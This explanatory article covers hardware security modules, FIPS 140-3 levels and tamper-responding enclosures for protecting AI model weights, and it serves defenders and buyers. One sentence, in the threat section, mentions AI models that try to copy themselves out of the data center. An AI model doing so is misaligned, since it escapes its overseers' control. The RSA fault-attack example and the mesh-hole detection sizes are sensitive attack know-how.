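# Hardware security modules and FIPS 140-3 Level 4 in AI data centers

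## What a hardware security module is and what it protects in an AI data center

A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated, tamper-protected computer that stores cryptographic keys and performs operations with them internally. Other machines send it requests and receive results, and its most important keys never leave it in readable form. Some HSMs are plug-in cards, and others are boxes that fit in a server rack. Crypto4A (2026), a Canadian manufacturer, lists banking transactions, digital identities, government communications and defense systems among the uses of HSMs.

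A newer use for HSMs is protecting the weights of large AI models, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training and without the developer's restrictions. An obvious defense is to encrypt the weights and keep the key in an HSM. Buyers can use independent testing to judge how much to rely on a given HSM. The standard for that testing in the United States and Canada is FIPS 140-3, which has four security levels, with Level 4 the highest.

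### Keys, encryption and signatures

Encryption turns readable data (plaintext) into coded data (ciphertext), and decryption turns it back. Both combine a published algorithm with a key, a random number that the owner keeps secret. A common key size is 256 bits, which allows about 10^77 different keys. A billion machines that each tried a billion keys a second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. Thieves therefore steal the key, or gain access to a machine that is allowed to use it, rather than trying to guess it.

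Digital signatures need a pair of keys, one private and one public. To sign a file, software computes a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, and then uses the private key to calculate a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the file is unchanged and that the signature came from the matching private key. A certificate is a small signed file that identifies the machine or organization a public key belongs to.

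Encryption reduces the amount of data an operator has to guard. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes (RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, 2024), and copies of them sit on storage arrays and in backups. Once those copies are encrypted, a thief can't read them without the 32-byte key, which is stored elsewhere.

The size of the weights helps the defender, though, as RAND notes. Two terabytes take about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit line and nearly two days over a 100-megabit one, which gives monitoring software a chance to detect the transfer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit industry task force, proposes a physical cap on the bandwidth out of the enclosures that hold the weights, so that theft would fail even if the other defenses did. Such a cap doesn't protect a 32-byte key, which fits in a single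 network packet, or on a scrap of paper as 64 characters. If an operator encrypts the weights but leaves the key in a file on a server, an attacker can steal the key much less conspicuously than the weights. An HSM is meant to prevent this by holding the key where no ordinary command can read it out.

An HSM does little to protect the research ideas behind a model. Unlike weights, which are a single digital artifact that software can encrypt, these ideas are spread over source code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can give some of them away, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out.

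### One request, step by step

Suppose a company has finished new firmware, the low-level software built into a device, for its accelerators (the GPUs and other chips that do the AI computation). A build server now needs to get the firmware signed. The signing key is stored in a database in wrapped form, meaning it is encrypted with another key that is held only inside the HSM.

1. The build server opens an encrypted connection to the HSM and authenticates, typically with a certificate or a password. The HSM checks whether this client has permission to sign with this key.
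2. The server sends the hash of the firmware together with the wrapped signing key. The HSM unwraps the key in its internal memory. With a sound wrapping method, this step fails if anyone has altered the wrapped key.
3. The HSM calculates the signature.
4. It returns the signature, which is between a few dozen and a few thousand bytes long depending on the algorithm, and clears its working copy of the signing key.
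5. It writes a log entry: which client, which key, what operation, when.

The build server never holds the signing key, so an intruder who takes over the server cannot steal it. But while in control of the server, the intruder can submit malicious firmware and receive valid signatures for it. The HSM checks credentials and permissions, but it cannot determine from a hash whether the firmware is malicious.

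Reading stored weights follows the same steps, except that the HSM releases a key. During training, the cluster regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a snapshot of the weights, and encrypts it with a data key. A root key inside the HSM wraps the data key. To load the checkpoint, a machine authenticates and sends the wrapped data key to the HSM, which unwraps it and sends it back. Decrypting the whole checkpoint inside the HSM would be safer in principle, but HSMs are suited to short operations, and passing terabytes through one would leave expensive chips idle. The machine therefore does the bulk decryption in its own memory, so the data key and the decrypted weights are outside the HSM, while the root key stays inside.

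### The keys a training cluster depends on

Besides storage keys, a cluster depends on keys that are never used directly on the weights, and losing one of those can be just as bad.

| Key | Its job in the cluster | What a thief can do with it | What replacing it repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage encryption keys | Encrypt checkpoints, finished weights, training data and backups | Read every encrypted copy within reach | Protects new files; copies already taken stay readable |
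| Firmware and code signing keys | Let machines reject software that the operator has not approved | Sign malicious software that machines accept as genuine | Stops further forgeries once every machine rejects the old key |
| Machine identity keys | Prove to the rest of the cluster which machine is asking | Pose as a trusted machine and request data keys or weights | Shuts out the impostor; data already handed over is gone |
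| Link keys | Encrypt traffic between sites | Impersonate one end of a link, and in some designs read its traffic | Protects later traffic |

The signing keys are arguably the most dangerous to lose. A thief with a signing key can put altered firmware on the accelerators and wait for the cluster to decrypt the weights during normal operation, without needing a storage key, which is useful only to someone who also has the ciphertext. Much of the draft by Thiergart and colleagues relies on signature checks that allow only approved software to run inside the isolated zones that hold the weights.

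The machine identity keys in the table normally stay outside the HSM, each in a protected part of one of the machine's own chips. The private key of the certificate authority, the service that signs all the machines' certificates, belongs in the HSM. A thief who stole it could create any number of false identities, rather than the single one that a machine's key would provide.

The damage from a stolen link key depends on the design of the encryption equipment. Good equipment agrees on a fresh session key for each connection and discards it afterwards, so someone who steals the long-term key can impersonate one end of the link but cannot decrypt recordings of old traffic. If both ends rely on one fixed shared key, the thief can decrypt every recording. Thiergart and colleagues call for two encryption devices in series on each link between sites, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in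 one does not expose the traffic.

### The attackers

An HSM is most clearly useful against a remote intruder, who gets in through a software flaw or a stolen password. Even with full control of a server, the intruder can only use the keys that never leave the HSM, not copy them.

A technician with access to the rack could also pull a drive, attach a device to a cable, or steal the HSM. The tools can be cheap. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless to the thief, and tamper protection is meant to stop the thief from extracting keys from a stolen HSM.

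An administrator doesn't need to break in or use tools, because the system treats an administrator's requests as legitimate. For its report, RAND interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, who broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The usual countermeasure is to require several people for the most sensitive operations, so that no single person can be bribed or threatened into carrying them out.

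State intelligence services can do all of this at once. RAND lists 38 ways of stealing weights, including extortion, placing a candidate in a job, compromising equipment before it reaches the customer, and armed break-ins. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attack comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They also count AI models that try to copy themselves out of the data center as insiders, but the first version of their draft contains no measures specific to that case.

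The likelihood of the physical attacks is hard to estimate. RAND's experts gave fairly similar estimates for ordinary hacking, but their estimates varied widely for physical access, supply chain attacks and the recruitment of insiders, where much of the evidence is secret. This uncertainty matters to a buyer considering a Level 4 module, since resistance to physical attack is a large part of what the extra money pays for.

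RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a system can probably withstand. SL1 is enough against amateurs. SL2 holds against most professional but opportunistic attacks, and SL3 against organized cybercrime and insiders. An SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups. SL5 is for the few operations that the most capable states give top priority, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading AI developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Her estimate, now more than a year old, was an impression from working with the companies.

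These SLs are separate from the Levels of FIPS 140-3. An SL describes a whole organization, including its guards and hiring, while a FIPS Level describes one device or piece of software. The numbers don't correspond either. The draft standard for SL5 sets a minimum of Level 3, not Level 4, for the encryption devices on links between sites.

### The advice of April 2024, and where the HSM stops

In April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends encrypting model weights, outputs and logs in storage, and keeping the encryption keys in an HSM "for later on-demand decryption". For archived releases of a model, it recommends keeping the keys in an HSM or secure vault so that they are not stored with the encrypted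 data. It also recommends limiting access to the weights to a small set of privileged users, under two-person control.

The guidance is for organizations that run AI systems built by somebody else, on their own premises or in a private cloud. It is not aimed at the developers of the largest models, who have the most to lose, but its advice on keys is sound for them too. The agencies recommend using an HSM but don't specify a FIPS Level, so they leave open how strong the device should be. They also list "using an HSM" as an example of isolated storage for weights, which is easy to misread as advice to store the weights inside the device. Given the size of the weights, the workable reading is that the encrypted weights are kept in ordinary storage and the HSM holds the keys.

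An HSM does not protect model weights after "on-demand decryption." Accelerators, which are outside the HSM, need the weights in readable form to train the model further or answer questions. An attacker who can read the accelerators' memory can therefore get the weights without the key, regardless of the HSM's FIPS 140-3 level.

Thiergart and colleagues therefore call for tamper protection around the accelerators' computing cores and memory, where data is unencrypted during computation. They add that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. Operators can narrow the gap with trusted execution environments, processor modes that isolate and encrypt a program's memory against the rest of the machine. In 2024, RAND made a more ambitious proposal for HSM-like devices with an interface specialized for machine learning, which it presented as a subject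 for research and development.

### FIPS 140 from 1982 to 2026

HSM makers submit their products for testing against FIPS 140, a US government standard first issued in April 1982. The first version began as Federal Standard 1027 and covered equipment that used the Data Encryption Standard, the government's encryption algorithm at the time. In January 1994, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) replaced it with FIPS 140-1, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (1994), which a working group from government and industry had drafted. FIPS 140-1 set out four security levels for settings ranging from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location.

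NIST designed the 1994 requirements to protect against "cost-effective attacks" and gave hackers, organized crime and economic competitors as examples of attackers, but not intelligence services. The goal was to make an attack cost more than it could bring in. That is hard when the key decrypts the weights of a large model. RAND quotes training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. NIST also warned that conformance does not guarantee that the module or the system around it is secure.

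The term "cryptographic module" comes from this standard and means the exact hardware, firmware or software that a validation covers. An HSM can therefore be a cryptographic module or contain one, and software alone can also be one. In July 1995, NIST and its Canadian counterpart founded the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which reviews results from accredited private laboratories and issues the certificates. NIST's archived web page *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* gives May 25, 2001 as the release date of the next edition, FIPS 140-2.

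The Secretary of Commerce did not approve that edition's successor, FIPS 140-3, until March 2019, and NIST (2019) announced that testing would begin in September 2020. The new standard takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790:2012 instead of listing them itself. It made few major technical changes, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*; most of the work was in new procedures.

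US federal agencies must follow the standard wherever they require cryptographic protection. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* explains that they must treat data protected by unvalidated cryptography as unencrypted. A private AI company that does no government work does not have to follow these rules, but a certificate still gives it evidence that someone other than the seller has examined the device.

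The CMVP stopped accepting new modules under FIPS 140-2 in April 2022 and let existing certificates remain active until September 21, 2026. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that those certificates moved to the Historical list on that date. Agencies may keep using the affected modules in existing systems, but for new systems they need modules with a FIPS 140-3 certificate. NIST had warned buyers that there might be few of these to choose from for several years.

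## What FIPS 140-3 requires at each of its four levels

The requirements of FIPS 140-3 come from ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard sold for a fee. NIST amends it in a series of free documents, so anyone who wants to know what Level 4 requires of a manufacturer has to read both.

### How the standard is built

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish the requirements in ISO/IEC 19790. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, sets out a test for each requirement, listing the evidence the manufacturer must supply and the steps the laboratory must carry out. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2019), FIPS 140-3 uses an international standard because companies now build, sell and use commercial cryptography worldwide.

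ISO/IEC 19790 allows a national authority to modify it, and the CMVP does so through NIST's SP 800-140 series. The main document changes individual tests. Six others, lettered A to F, amend or replace the ISO annexes on subjects such as the security policy, approved algorithms and the measurement of side-channel leakage. The CMVP also clarifies requirements in its Implementation Guidance, which it revised several times in 2026.

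Zeroization is a good example of how the tests work. The one-sentence requirement is that a module must provide a way to erase its unprotected keys. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020), the main document of the SP 800-140 series, requires the tester to list the keys in the module, give the erase command and then try to use every key. The tester also checks that the erasure is too quick for an attacker to exploit. The laboratory must describe its method and results in the test report rather than just answer yes or no.

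ISO and IEC published new editions of both standards in February 2025, but the CMVP still tests against ISO/IEC 19790:2012, as corrected in 2015, and ISO/IEC 24759:2017. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, a web page last updated in November 2025, lists those older editions. NIST's log of later changes, *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, records no switch in 2026. An eventual switch looks likely, since CMVP staff helped refine the new text, according to *The Publication of ISO/IEC 19790:2025 and ISO/IEC 24759:2025* by atsec, a company that tests modules for manufacturers. For now, a claim of conformity with the 2025 edition does not mean that a module has FIPS 140-3 validation.

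The new edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), keeps the four levels and eleven requirement areas. Its foreword lists reworded and rearranged requirements, some additions and deletions, and a new annex on secure development and manufacturing. For an HSM buyer, the most important change concerns side-channel attacks.

### Eleven areas and one overall level

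The standard divides its requirements into eleven areas:

1. Module specification: what the module consists of and where the module boundary runs.
2. Interfaces: the ports and data paths through that boundary.
3. Roles, services and authentication: who may do what, and how the module recognizes them.
4. Software and firmware security: how the module checks that nobody has altered its code.
5. Operational environment: the operating system underneath, if there is one that users can change.
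6. Physical security: resistance to people who open, drill or probe the device.
7. Non-invasive security: resistance to side-channel attacks.
8. Sensitive security parameter management: how the module generates, accepts, stores and erases keys, passwords and similar values.
9. Self-tests: checks that the module runs on itself.
10. Life-cycle assurance: design, development, the manufacturer's own testing, delivery and disposal.
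11. Mitigation of other attacks: defenses against anything that the first ten areas leave out.

Each area gets its own level, and the overall level is the lowest of them. A module with Level 4 physical security and Level 3 in everything else is therefore a Level 3 module, even if its marketing emphasizes the Level 4 rating. Areas that don't apply are not counted, such as physical security for a software-only module. The certificate lists the rating for each area, and a buyer worried about one kind of attack should check those ratings first.

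The four levels differ in how well the module guards the key and in how thoroughly the manufacturer has to document and test the design. ISO/IEC 19790 uses the same cryptographic techniques at every level, so a 256-bit key is as hard to guess at Level 1 as at Level 4.

atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements Introduced with FIPS 140-3 (ISO/IEC 19790)* (2020) counts 366 laboratory test steps at Level 1, 454 at Level 2, 480 at Level 3 and 501 at Level 4. Physical security accounts for 14, 27, 68 and 77 of these. Between Levels 2 and 3 the total rises less than the physical part because the operating environment accounts for 50 steps at Level 2 and none at Level 3. By this measure, the largest increase in physical testing comes at Level 3, and Level 4 adds only 21 steps, nine of them physical. The count is a poor guide to cost, though, because a single extra step may force the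 manufacturer to redesign the whole enclosure.

### The four levels compared

The table covers the five subjects that matter most for an HSM. Its sources are atsec's summary, a one-page chart by the same laboratory, Schaffer, and AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide for companies that build modules around AMD's chips.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Production-grade components | Also an opaque cover or coating, and tamper evidence | Also a strong enclosure or hard coating, barriers to probing, and tamper response on removable covers and doors | Also tamper detection and response around the whole module |
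| Operator authentication | Separate roles, no login required | Login by role or by individual | Login by individual | Login by individual with at least two factors |
| Entry and output of keys that people carry | Readable form allowed | Readable form allowed | Encrypted, over a trusted channel, or in split parts | As Level 3, with multi-factor login for trusted channels and split parts |
| Zeroization | Operator may follow a written procedure | Module erases the keys itself and signals completion | As Level 2, plus immediate erasure on tampering with covers or doors | As Level 3, plus a full erasure that returns the module to its factory state |
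| Environmental protection | None | None | EFP or environmental failure testing | EFP, plus protection against induced faults |

The row on keys applies to keys that people bring to the module by hand, for example on a memory stick or a sheet of paper. Modules that exchange keys automatically over a network must use approved methods at every level, and keys sent over a wireless link must always be encrypted.

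A trusted channel is a protected path between the module and a person or device that other programs on the same machine cannot eavesdrop on. Suppose instead that a 256-bit key is split between two administrators. One receives a random 256-bit number, and the other receives the result of combining that number with the key bit by bit. Either number alone looks random and reveals only the key's length. The module recovers the key once both administrators have entered their parts. Schaffer requires at least two parts, a separate login for each, and a written argument from the manufacturer that someone holding all but one of the parts learns nothing about the key except its length.

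Levels 1 and 2 allow an administrator to type in a complete root key from paper, so anyone who has seen the paper knows the key. That is reason enough to rule out both levels for a key that protects model weights.

### What Level 4 adds to Level 3

The most expensive addition at Level 4 is probably the tamper-detection envelope, a layer that surrounds the module on every side and is usually made of a fine mesh of conductors. The module must respond wherever an attacker breaks through it. At Level 3 the module only has to detect tampering at removable covers and doors, commonly with a switch under the lid that triggers erasure of the keys. An attacker who knows where the switches are can cut through a side wall instead. This takes skill and tools, because the Level 3 enclosure must be strong and must obstruct probes pushed in through openings, but the module doesn't have to detect the cut.

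Level 4 also requires protection against induced faults. An attacker makes the chip miscalculate at a chosen moment, for instance with a brief dip in supply voltage, a disturbed clock signal, a laser or an electromagnetic pulse. The fault may make the processor skip the instruction that checks a password. With some signature methods, such as the widely used RSA, a faulty signature can also reveal the private key.

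An RSA public key contains a public exponent e and a number n, which is the product of two secret primes p and q. To save time, many devices calculate the signature separately modulo p and modulo q, then combine the results. If a fault corrupts only the result modulo q, anyone who knows the signed value m and the faulty signature s can compute p as the greatest common divisor of s^e − m and n.

For example, suppose p = 5, q = 11, n = 55, e = 3 and m = 2. The correct signature is 18, because 18³ = 5832 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. A fault in the half of the calculation done modulo 11 might produce 8 instead. Then 8³ − 2 = 510, and the greatest common divisor of 510 and 55 is 5, one of the secret primes. Real keys have primes hundreds of digits long, but a laptop can still easily find the common divisor. One faulty signature is enough if the message padding is predictable. A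 common defense is to verify each signature before releasing it.

Operators see the difference between Level 3 and Level 4 when they log in. A Level 3 module must identify each operator individually, but a password can be enough. Level 4 requires at least two different kinds of proof, such as a smart card and a PIN, so someone who sees an administrator type the PIN can't log in with it alone. The same requirement applies to split key parts and the trusted channel.

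Up to Level 3, zeroization only has to erase unprotected keys, meaning those in readable form. Keys that the module has encrypted with an approved algorithm may stay in its memory, on the reasoning that they are useless once the key that encrypts them is gone. At Level 4, a full zeroization also erases the encrypted keys and returns the module to its factory state. This is useful when an operator sells or returns a device, but it makes an accidental erasure harder to recover from, because staff have to set up the module from the beginning and reload the root key from a backup.

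The manufacturer of a Level 4 module must annotate the module's design documents with the conditions that hold before and after each component runs. On delivery, the customer's operator must authenticate using information from the manufacturer, which makes it harder to swap the module in transit. Level 4 is easier in one respect than it was under FIPS 140-2, which required a formal model. atsec notes that FIPS 140-3 dropped this requirement.

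### Heat, cold and voltage

Keys are at risk when a device runs outside its normal temperature or voltage range. Memory chips hold their contents longer after a power cut if they are very cold, so an attacker may chill a module before cutting its power and then try to read what remains. Low voltage causes calculation errors of the kind just described, and extreme heat may disable a sensor. FIPS 140-3 accepts two ways of addressing these risks at Level 3.

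With environmental failure protection (EFP), every unit sold contains circuits that continuously measure temperature and voltage. If either leaves the normal range, the module must shut down or immediately erase its unprotected keys.

Environmental failure testing needs no such circuits. The laboratory cools and heats the module from its normal temperature, and lowers and raises its supply voltage in the same way. According to Schaffer, the module may keep working normally, shut down or erase its keys. A rugged module can therefore pass without a temperature sensor. The manufacturer may also combine the two methods, for example by using EFP for voltage and testing for temperature.

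Level 4 accepts only EFP, which is active in the customer's rack and doesn't depend on how closely each unit matches the sample tested in the laboratory. A Level 4 module can comply either by erasing its keys or by shutting down when it overheats. The difference matters in a data center, where cooling sometimes fails. A module that shuts down will probably be back within the hour, but one that erases its keys can't be used until somebody restores them. The security policy has to state which the module does and at what temperatures and voltages, so a buyer can compare those limits with the conditions in the rack before ordering. In 2026 the CMVP added guidance headed "Environmental Testing", which is worth checking when writing these limits into a contract.

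At Levels 3 and 4, the laboratory also tests the hardness of the coating or case at the lowest and highest temperatures the manufacturer expects for operating, storing or shipping the module. It tests both extremes because resins tend to turn brittle in the cold and soft in the heat, and an attacker could exploit either.

### Side-channel attacks

A chip's power use and faint radio emissions vary slightly with the data it handles. Side-channel attacks, which FIPS 140-3 calls non-invasive attacks, recover keys from these variations, or from the time an operation takes, without opening the device.

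The best-known method works on the key one byte at a time. The attacker records the module's power use while it encrypts several thousand known inputs. For each of the byte's 256 possible values, the attacker calculates what an early step of the encryption would have produced from each input and estimates how much power that would have used. The estimates for the correct value match the recordings best. A 256-bit key has 32 bytes, so this method takes 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses, while a search through whole keys would need up to 2^256.

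On paper, FIPS 140-3 covers side-channel attacks. Manufacturers must document their defenses at every level, and at Levels 3 and 4 a laboratory must test them against approved metrics, which set the number of measurements and the maximum leakage allowed. FIPS 140-2 had no separate area for these attacks.

No approved metrics appear to be in force, and without one a laboratory has nothing to measure against. The ISO standard leaves the metrics to its Annex F, which the CMVP may replace with its own list. NIST lists a document for that purpose, SP 800-140F, dated March 2020, and an August 2021 revision that was still a draft more than four years later. ISO/IEC 17825 provides a method for testing side-channel defenses at Levels 3 and 4, and the 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 adds it to Annex F. For the method to count towards a certificate, the CMVP would have to adopt that edition or name the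 method in its own list.

Level 4 is therefore no guarantee against side-channel attacks. Even by atsec's count, the area has the same four test steps at Levels 3 and 4. Many HSMs contain good defenses, such as random delays or calculations on masked values, and a manufacturer can describe them under "mitigation of other attacks". At Level 4, it must also document how it tested them. Buyers concerned about these attacks should ask for the test results, or for an evaluation under a different scheme that includes side-channel measurements.

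How much this matters depends on where the module is installed. Measuring its power use requires equipment close to the device. A technician with regular access to the rack could install that equipment, but network access alone would not be enough. Timing attacks sometimes work over a network.

### One circuit board from Level 2 to Level 4

An example module is a plug-in card with a processor, a memory chip for firmware and encrypted keys, a small battery-backed memory for the root key, and a connector to the server. The processor could be AMD's Zynq UltraScale+, which combines processor cores with programmable logic. The same processor can be used at all three levels, because most of the changes between levels are to what surrounds it.

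For Level 2, the manufacturer puts an opaque cover over the components and fixes it with seals that tear when someone lifts it. The card checks its firmware at start-up with a digital signature or a keyed checksum. Staff may share one administrator role and load the root key unencrypted. A thief with a screwdriver can open the card, attach a probe and read the key. The torn seal shows that someone opened the card, but only if someone inspects it afterwards.

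Level 3 requires a rigid metal case or a block of hard resin instead of the simple cover. If the case has a removable lid, opening it must trigger a switch that erases the root key, and the battery keeps that circuit working while the card is unplugged. Any ventilation openings must be bent or baffled so that a straight probe can't reach the components. Each seal must have its own number so that a thief can't replace a torn one with an identical copy. In the firmware, each administrator gets a personal login, and root keys now arrive encrypted, over a trusted channel or in parts. The card must also repeat its self-tests periodically and automatically, record the latest error, and check its firmware with a digital signature. The manufacturer must either submit samples for environmental failure testing or add sensors instead.

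At Level 4, the manufacturer must wrap the whole board in a detection envelope, because a lid switch is no longer enough. The battery-backed memory and the erase circuit sit inside the envelope, and only the connector's wires pass through it. Voltage and temperature sensors become mandatory, as do defenses against short glitches, such as doing a calculation twice and comparing the results. Administrators log in with a smart card as well as a password, and the full erase command now clears the encrypted keys too. Repair becomes impractical because opening the envelope, even to replace a failed memory chip, triggers the erasure.

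AMD offers logic that monitors the chip's debug port, erases the chip's key memory when an alarm goes off, and accepts alarm signals from sensors elsewhere on the board. It leaves coatings and enclosures to the company that builds the module. Readers can therefore learn little about the physical security of the finished card from a data sheet that advertises a chip as suitable for FIPS 140-3.

### What no level tests

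The tests cover only what is inside the module boundary, which excludes the application that sends requests to the module, the server running that application, the network and the building. A Level 4 module signs malicious firmware for a hijacked build server just as a Level 1 module would. The laboratory checks that the module enforces its access rules, but not whether the operator has given access to the right machines.

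FIPS 140-3 also does not test the staff. At Level 4, an administrator must present a smart card and a PIN, but these checks don't show whether the administrator has taken a bribe or keeps the PIN with the card. No level requires the operator to have a working backup of the root key, which is a more serious omission at the higher levels because the module erases keys more readily.

Testing also provides limited assurance about the module itself. The laboratory checks the module against a fixed list of requirements and is not asked to look for other ways to attack it. Schaffer requires the manufacturer to list publicly known vulnerabilities and show that they are harmless or have been addressed, but the list will not include unreported flaws. ISO/IEC leaves the owner of the information to decide whether the protection is adequate.

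A certificate also doesn't cover how a particular customer has installed the device. *Testing cryptographic modules in their field* (2025), a separate ISO/IEC specification, provides checklists for examining modules of all four levels where an organization uses them. It refers to the 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, so an auditor who applies it to a module with a current FIPS 140-3 certificate has to allow for the differences between that edition and the one FIPS 140-3 uses.

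## How a tamper-responding enclosure detects an attack and erases keys

A tamper-responding enclosure surrounds the circuits of an HSM with sensors and erases the keys when the sensors detect an intrusion. Strong walls alone would not protect the keys for long. In a 1973 lecture cited in *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022), David Boak of the US National Security Agency claimed that even the best safes withstand an expert's brute force for only several minutes, and steel has not become much harder since then.

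Seals are also weak protection against a skilled attacker. Smith and Weingart (1999) feared in *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* that someone could open a device, alter it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. The customer who unpacks the device probably lacks the skill to notice, and in some cases the customer is the attacker.

Their paper describes the IBM 4758, a plug-in card that went on sale in August 1997 and earned the first Level 4 certificate, under FIPS 140-1, in November 1998. Its 66 MHz processor is obsolete, but its enclosure is still a good guide to how these devices work. Götte and Scheuermann judged that the construction techniques had changed little in the two decades since.

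### The mesh and the resin

The most direct physical attack is probing, in which an attacker touches the wiring with a fine needle and reads the keys as electrical signals, or injects false signals. To reach the wiring, the attacker first has to drill, cut or dissolve whatever covers it, which the mesh is meant to detect.

In the 4758, the mesh is a grid of fine conductors printed on flexible sheets. A monitoring circuit inside the package checks the grid for breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity. The sheets lie in several layers, and the circuit also detects contact between adjacent layers. An attacker who gets through the first layer must then get through the second, while damage to the first may still trigger the alarm.

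IBM wrapped these sheets around the circuit board like gift paper. The wires to the outside run through a thin flat cable that comes out between the folds, because a standard connector would have left a hole in the wrapping. IBM then embedded the package in resin, a step called potting, and enclosed it in a grounded metal shield.

The materials matter as much as the layout. Steve Weingart, one of the 4758's designers, explains in his survey *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000) that copper tracks on a rigid circuit board give only moderate security. Their regular spacing makes them easy to find, and an attacker can easily attach a wire to one and feed the monitoring circuit a false reading. The 4758 instead uses conductive organic lines in a resin of similar composition, so a solvent that removes the resin will probably damage the lines too. The flexible sheets also leave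 an uneven surface under the resin, so a machine that cuts to a fixed depth is likely to cut too deep somewhere.

### Erasing the keys

The 4758 keeps its most important secrets in a small static memory chip, which holds data only while it has power. Flash memory would keep them without a battery but takes much longer to erase. The static memory can be small because it only has to hold the top keys, which encrypt everything the card stores in flash.

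When a sensor raises the alarm, the following happens:

1. The monitoring circuit disconnects the memory chip from its supply and connects the chip's power pin to ground, which drains the remaining charge.
2. It electrically isolates the chip's data, address and control lines. Otherwise current could flow in through those lines and keep the memory alive.
3. It holds the processor in reset so that the card stops working.

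None of these steps needs the processor, which the attacker may already have disabled. Overwriting the memory with zeros and ones was the more common method in government specifications, but it needs reliable power throughout. Weingart considers physically destroying the memory the only completely reliable way to erase it and says designers normally reserve this method for the most sensitive uses.

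The same battery powers the monitoring circuit and the memory that holds the keys, so monitoring continues if a thief pulls the card out of the server. If the battery runs out, monitoring stops and the memory loses the keys.

Erasing also has to be fast. Weingart warns that a violent enough penetration could disable the erasing circuit before it acts. The attacker would then have up to a minute to restore power before the memory's contents decayed.

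### Cold, radiation and voltage

Some attacks leave the mesh intact and try to stop the erasure from working or make the processor malfunction. Each of the other sensors in the 4758 detects one of these attacks. The table also includes three defenses that need no sensor: the internal clocks, the inverted bits, and the shield with its power filter.

| Class of attack | Why it could succeed | Defense in the IBM 4758 |
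|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Very cold memory keeps its contents after losing power | Erases the keys below a set temperature |
| X-rays and other ionizing radiation | Exposure can fix the contents of memory so that erasure fails | Radiation sensor triggers erasure |
| Abnormal supply voltage | The processor may misread instructions | Reset when the voltage is too low, erasure when it is too high |
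| Irregular clock signals | The processor may skip a security check | The card generates its own internal clocks |
| Overheating | The processor makes errors or fails | Reset above the operating limit, erasure above the storage limit |
| Reading a memory cell's history | A value held for years can leave a lasting trace | Software regularly inverts the stored bits |
| Listening to emissions or power use | Both vary with the data | Metal shield and a filter on the power supply |

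According to Weingart, memory of the time began to retain its contents without power when cooled to just below the freezing point of water, for anything from seconds to hours. Shipments can also get that cold, so a designer can't choose an alarm temperature that shipping will never trigger.

Radiation sensors are less satisfactory because cheap ones measure the current intensity rather than the total dose, which is what affects the memory. In 2000, Weingart knew of no dose sensor that was small and cheap enough for these devices and used little enough power, so designers had to compromise on the alarm threshold.

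Weingart also warns that a chip may work correctly at its highest rated temperature and at its lowest rated voltage, but its manufacturer may never have specified how it behaves under both at once. The module's designer therefore has to find the combinations of temperature and voltage at which the whole circuit stays reliable, and set the limits for environmental failure protection accordingly.

### How small a hole the mesh detects

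The smallest hole that a mesh is certain to detect depends on the width of its tracks. In a single layer of parallel tracks of width w, separated by gaps of the same width, a hole is certain to raise the alarm only if it is wide enough to sever at least one track wherever the drill lands.

If the tracks and the gaps between them are each w wide, the hole that is hardest to detect starts just inside the edge of a track. It leaves a sliver of that track intact, so it must cross the rest of the track (almost w), the gap (w) and the whole of the next track (w) before it breaks one. With a single layer, a hole must therefore be 3w across to guarantee a break. Adding a second layer whose tracks lie over the gaps of the first reduces this to 2w, because every position then has a track on one layer or the other.

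*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) gives the same two formulas and applies them to a track width, w, of 6 mil (0.152 mm), which comes from the test requirements for payment terminals. At that width, the two-layer mesh is certain to detect a hole of 0.30 mm, and the single-layer mesh a hole of 0.46 mm.

Certified products differ widely in how fine their mesh is, and a buyer can't infer the fineness from the Level. Immler and colleagues compared the IBM 4765, a successor to the 4758, with a module from HP Atalla. IBM's envelope has four layers of tracks, at most 0.3 mm apart on the most sensitive layer, and the layout varies between devices. The HP module has a single loop of tracks 1 mm wide with 1 mm gaps. If the tracks all lie on one layer, a hole smaller than 3 mm may not cut any of them. Yet HP had a version of its module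 validated at Level 4 under FIPS 140-2, and the only apparent difference from the Level 3 version was the environmental failure protection.

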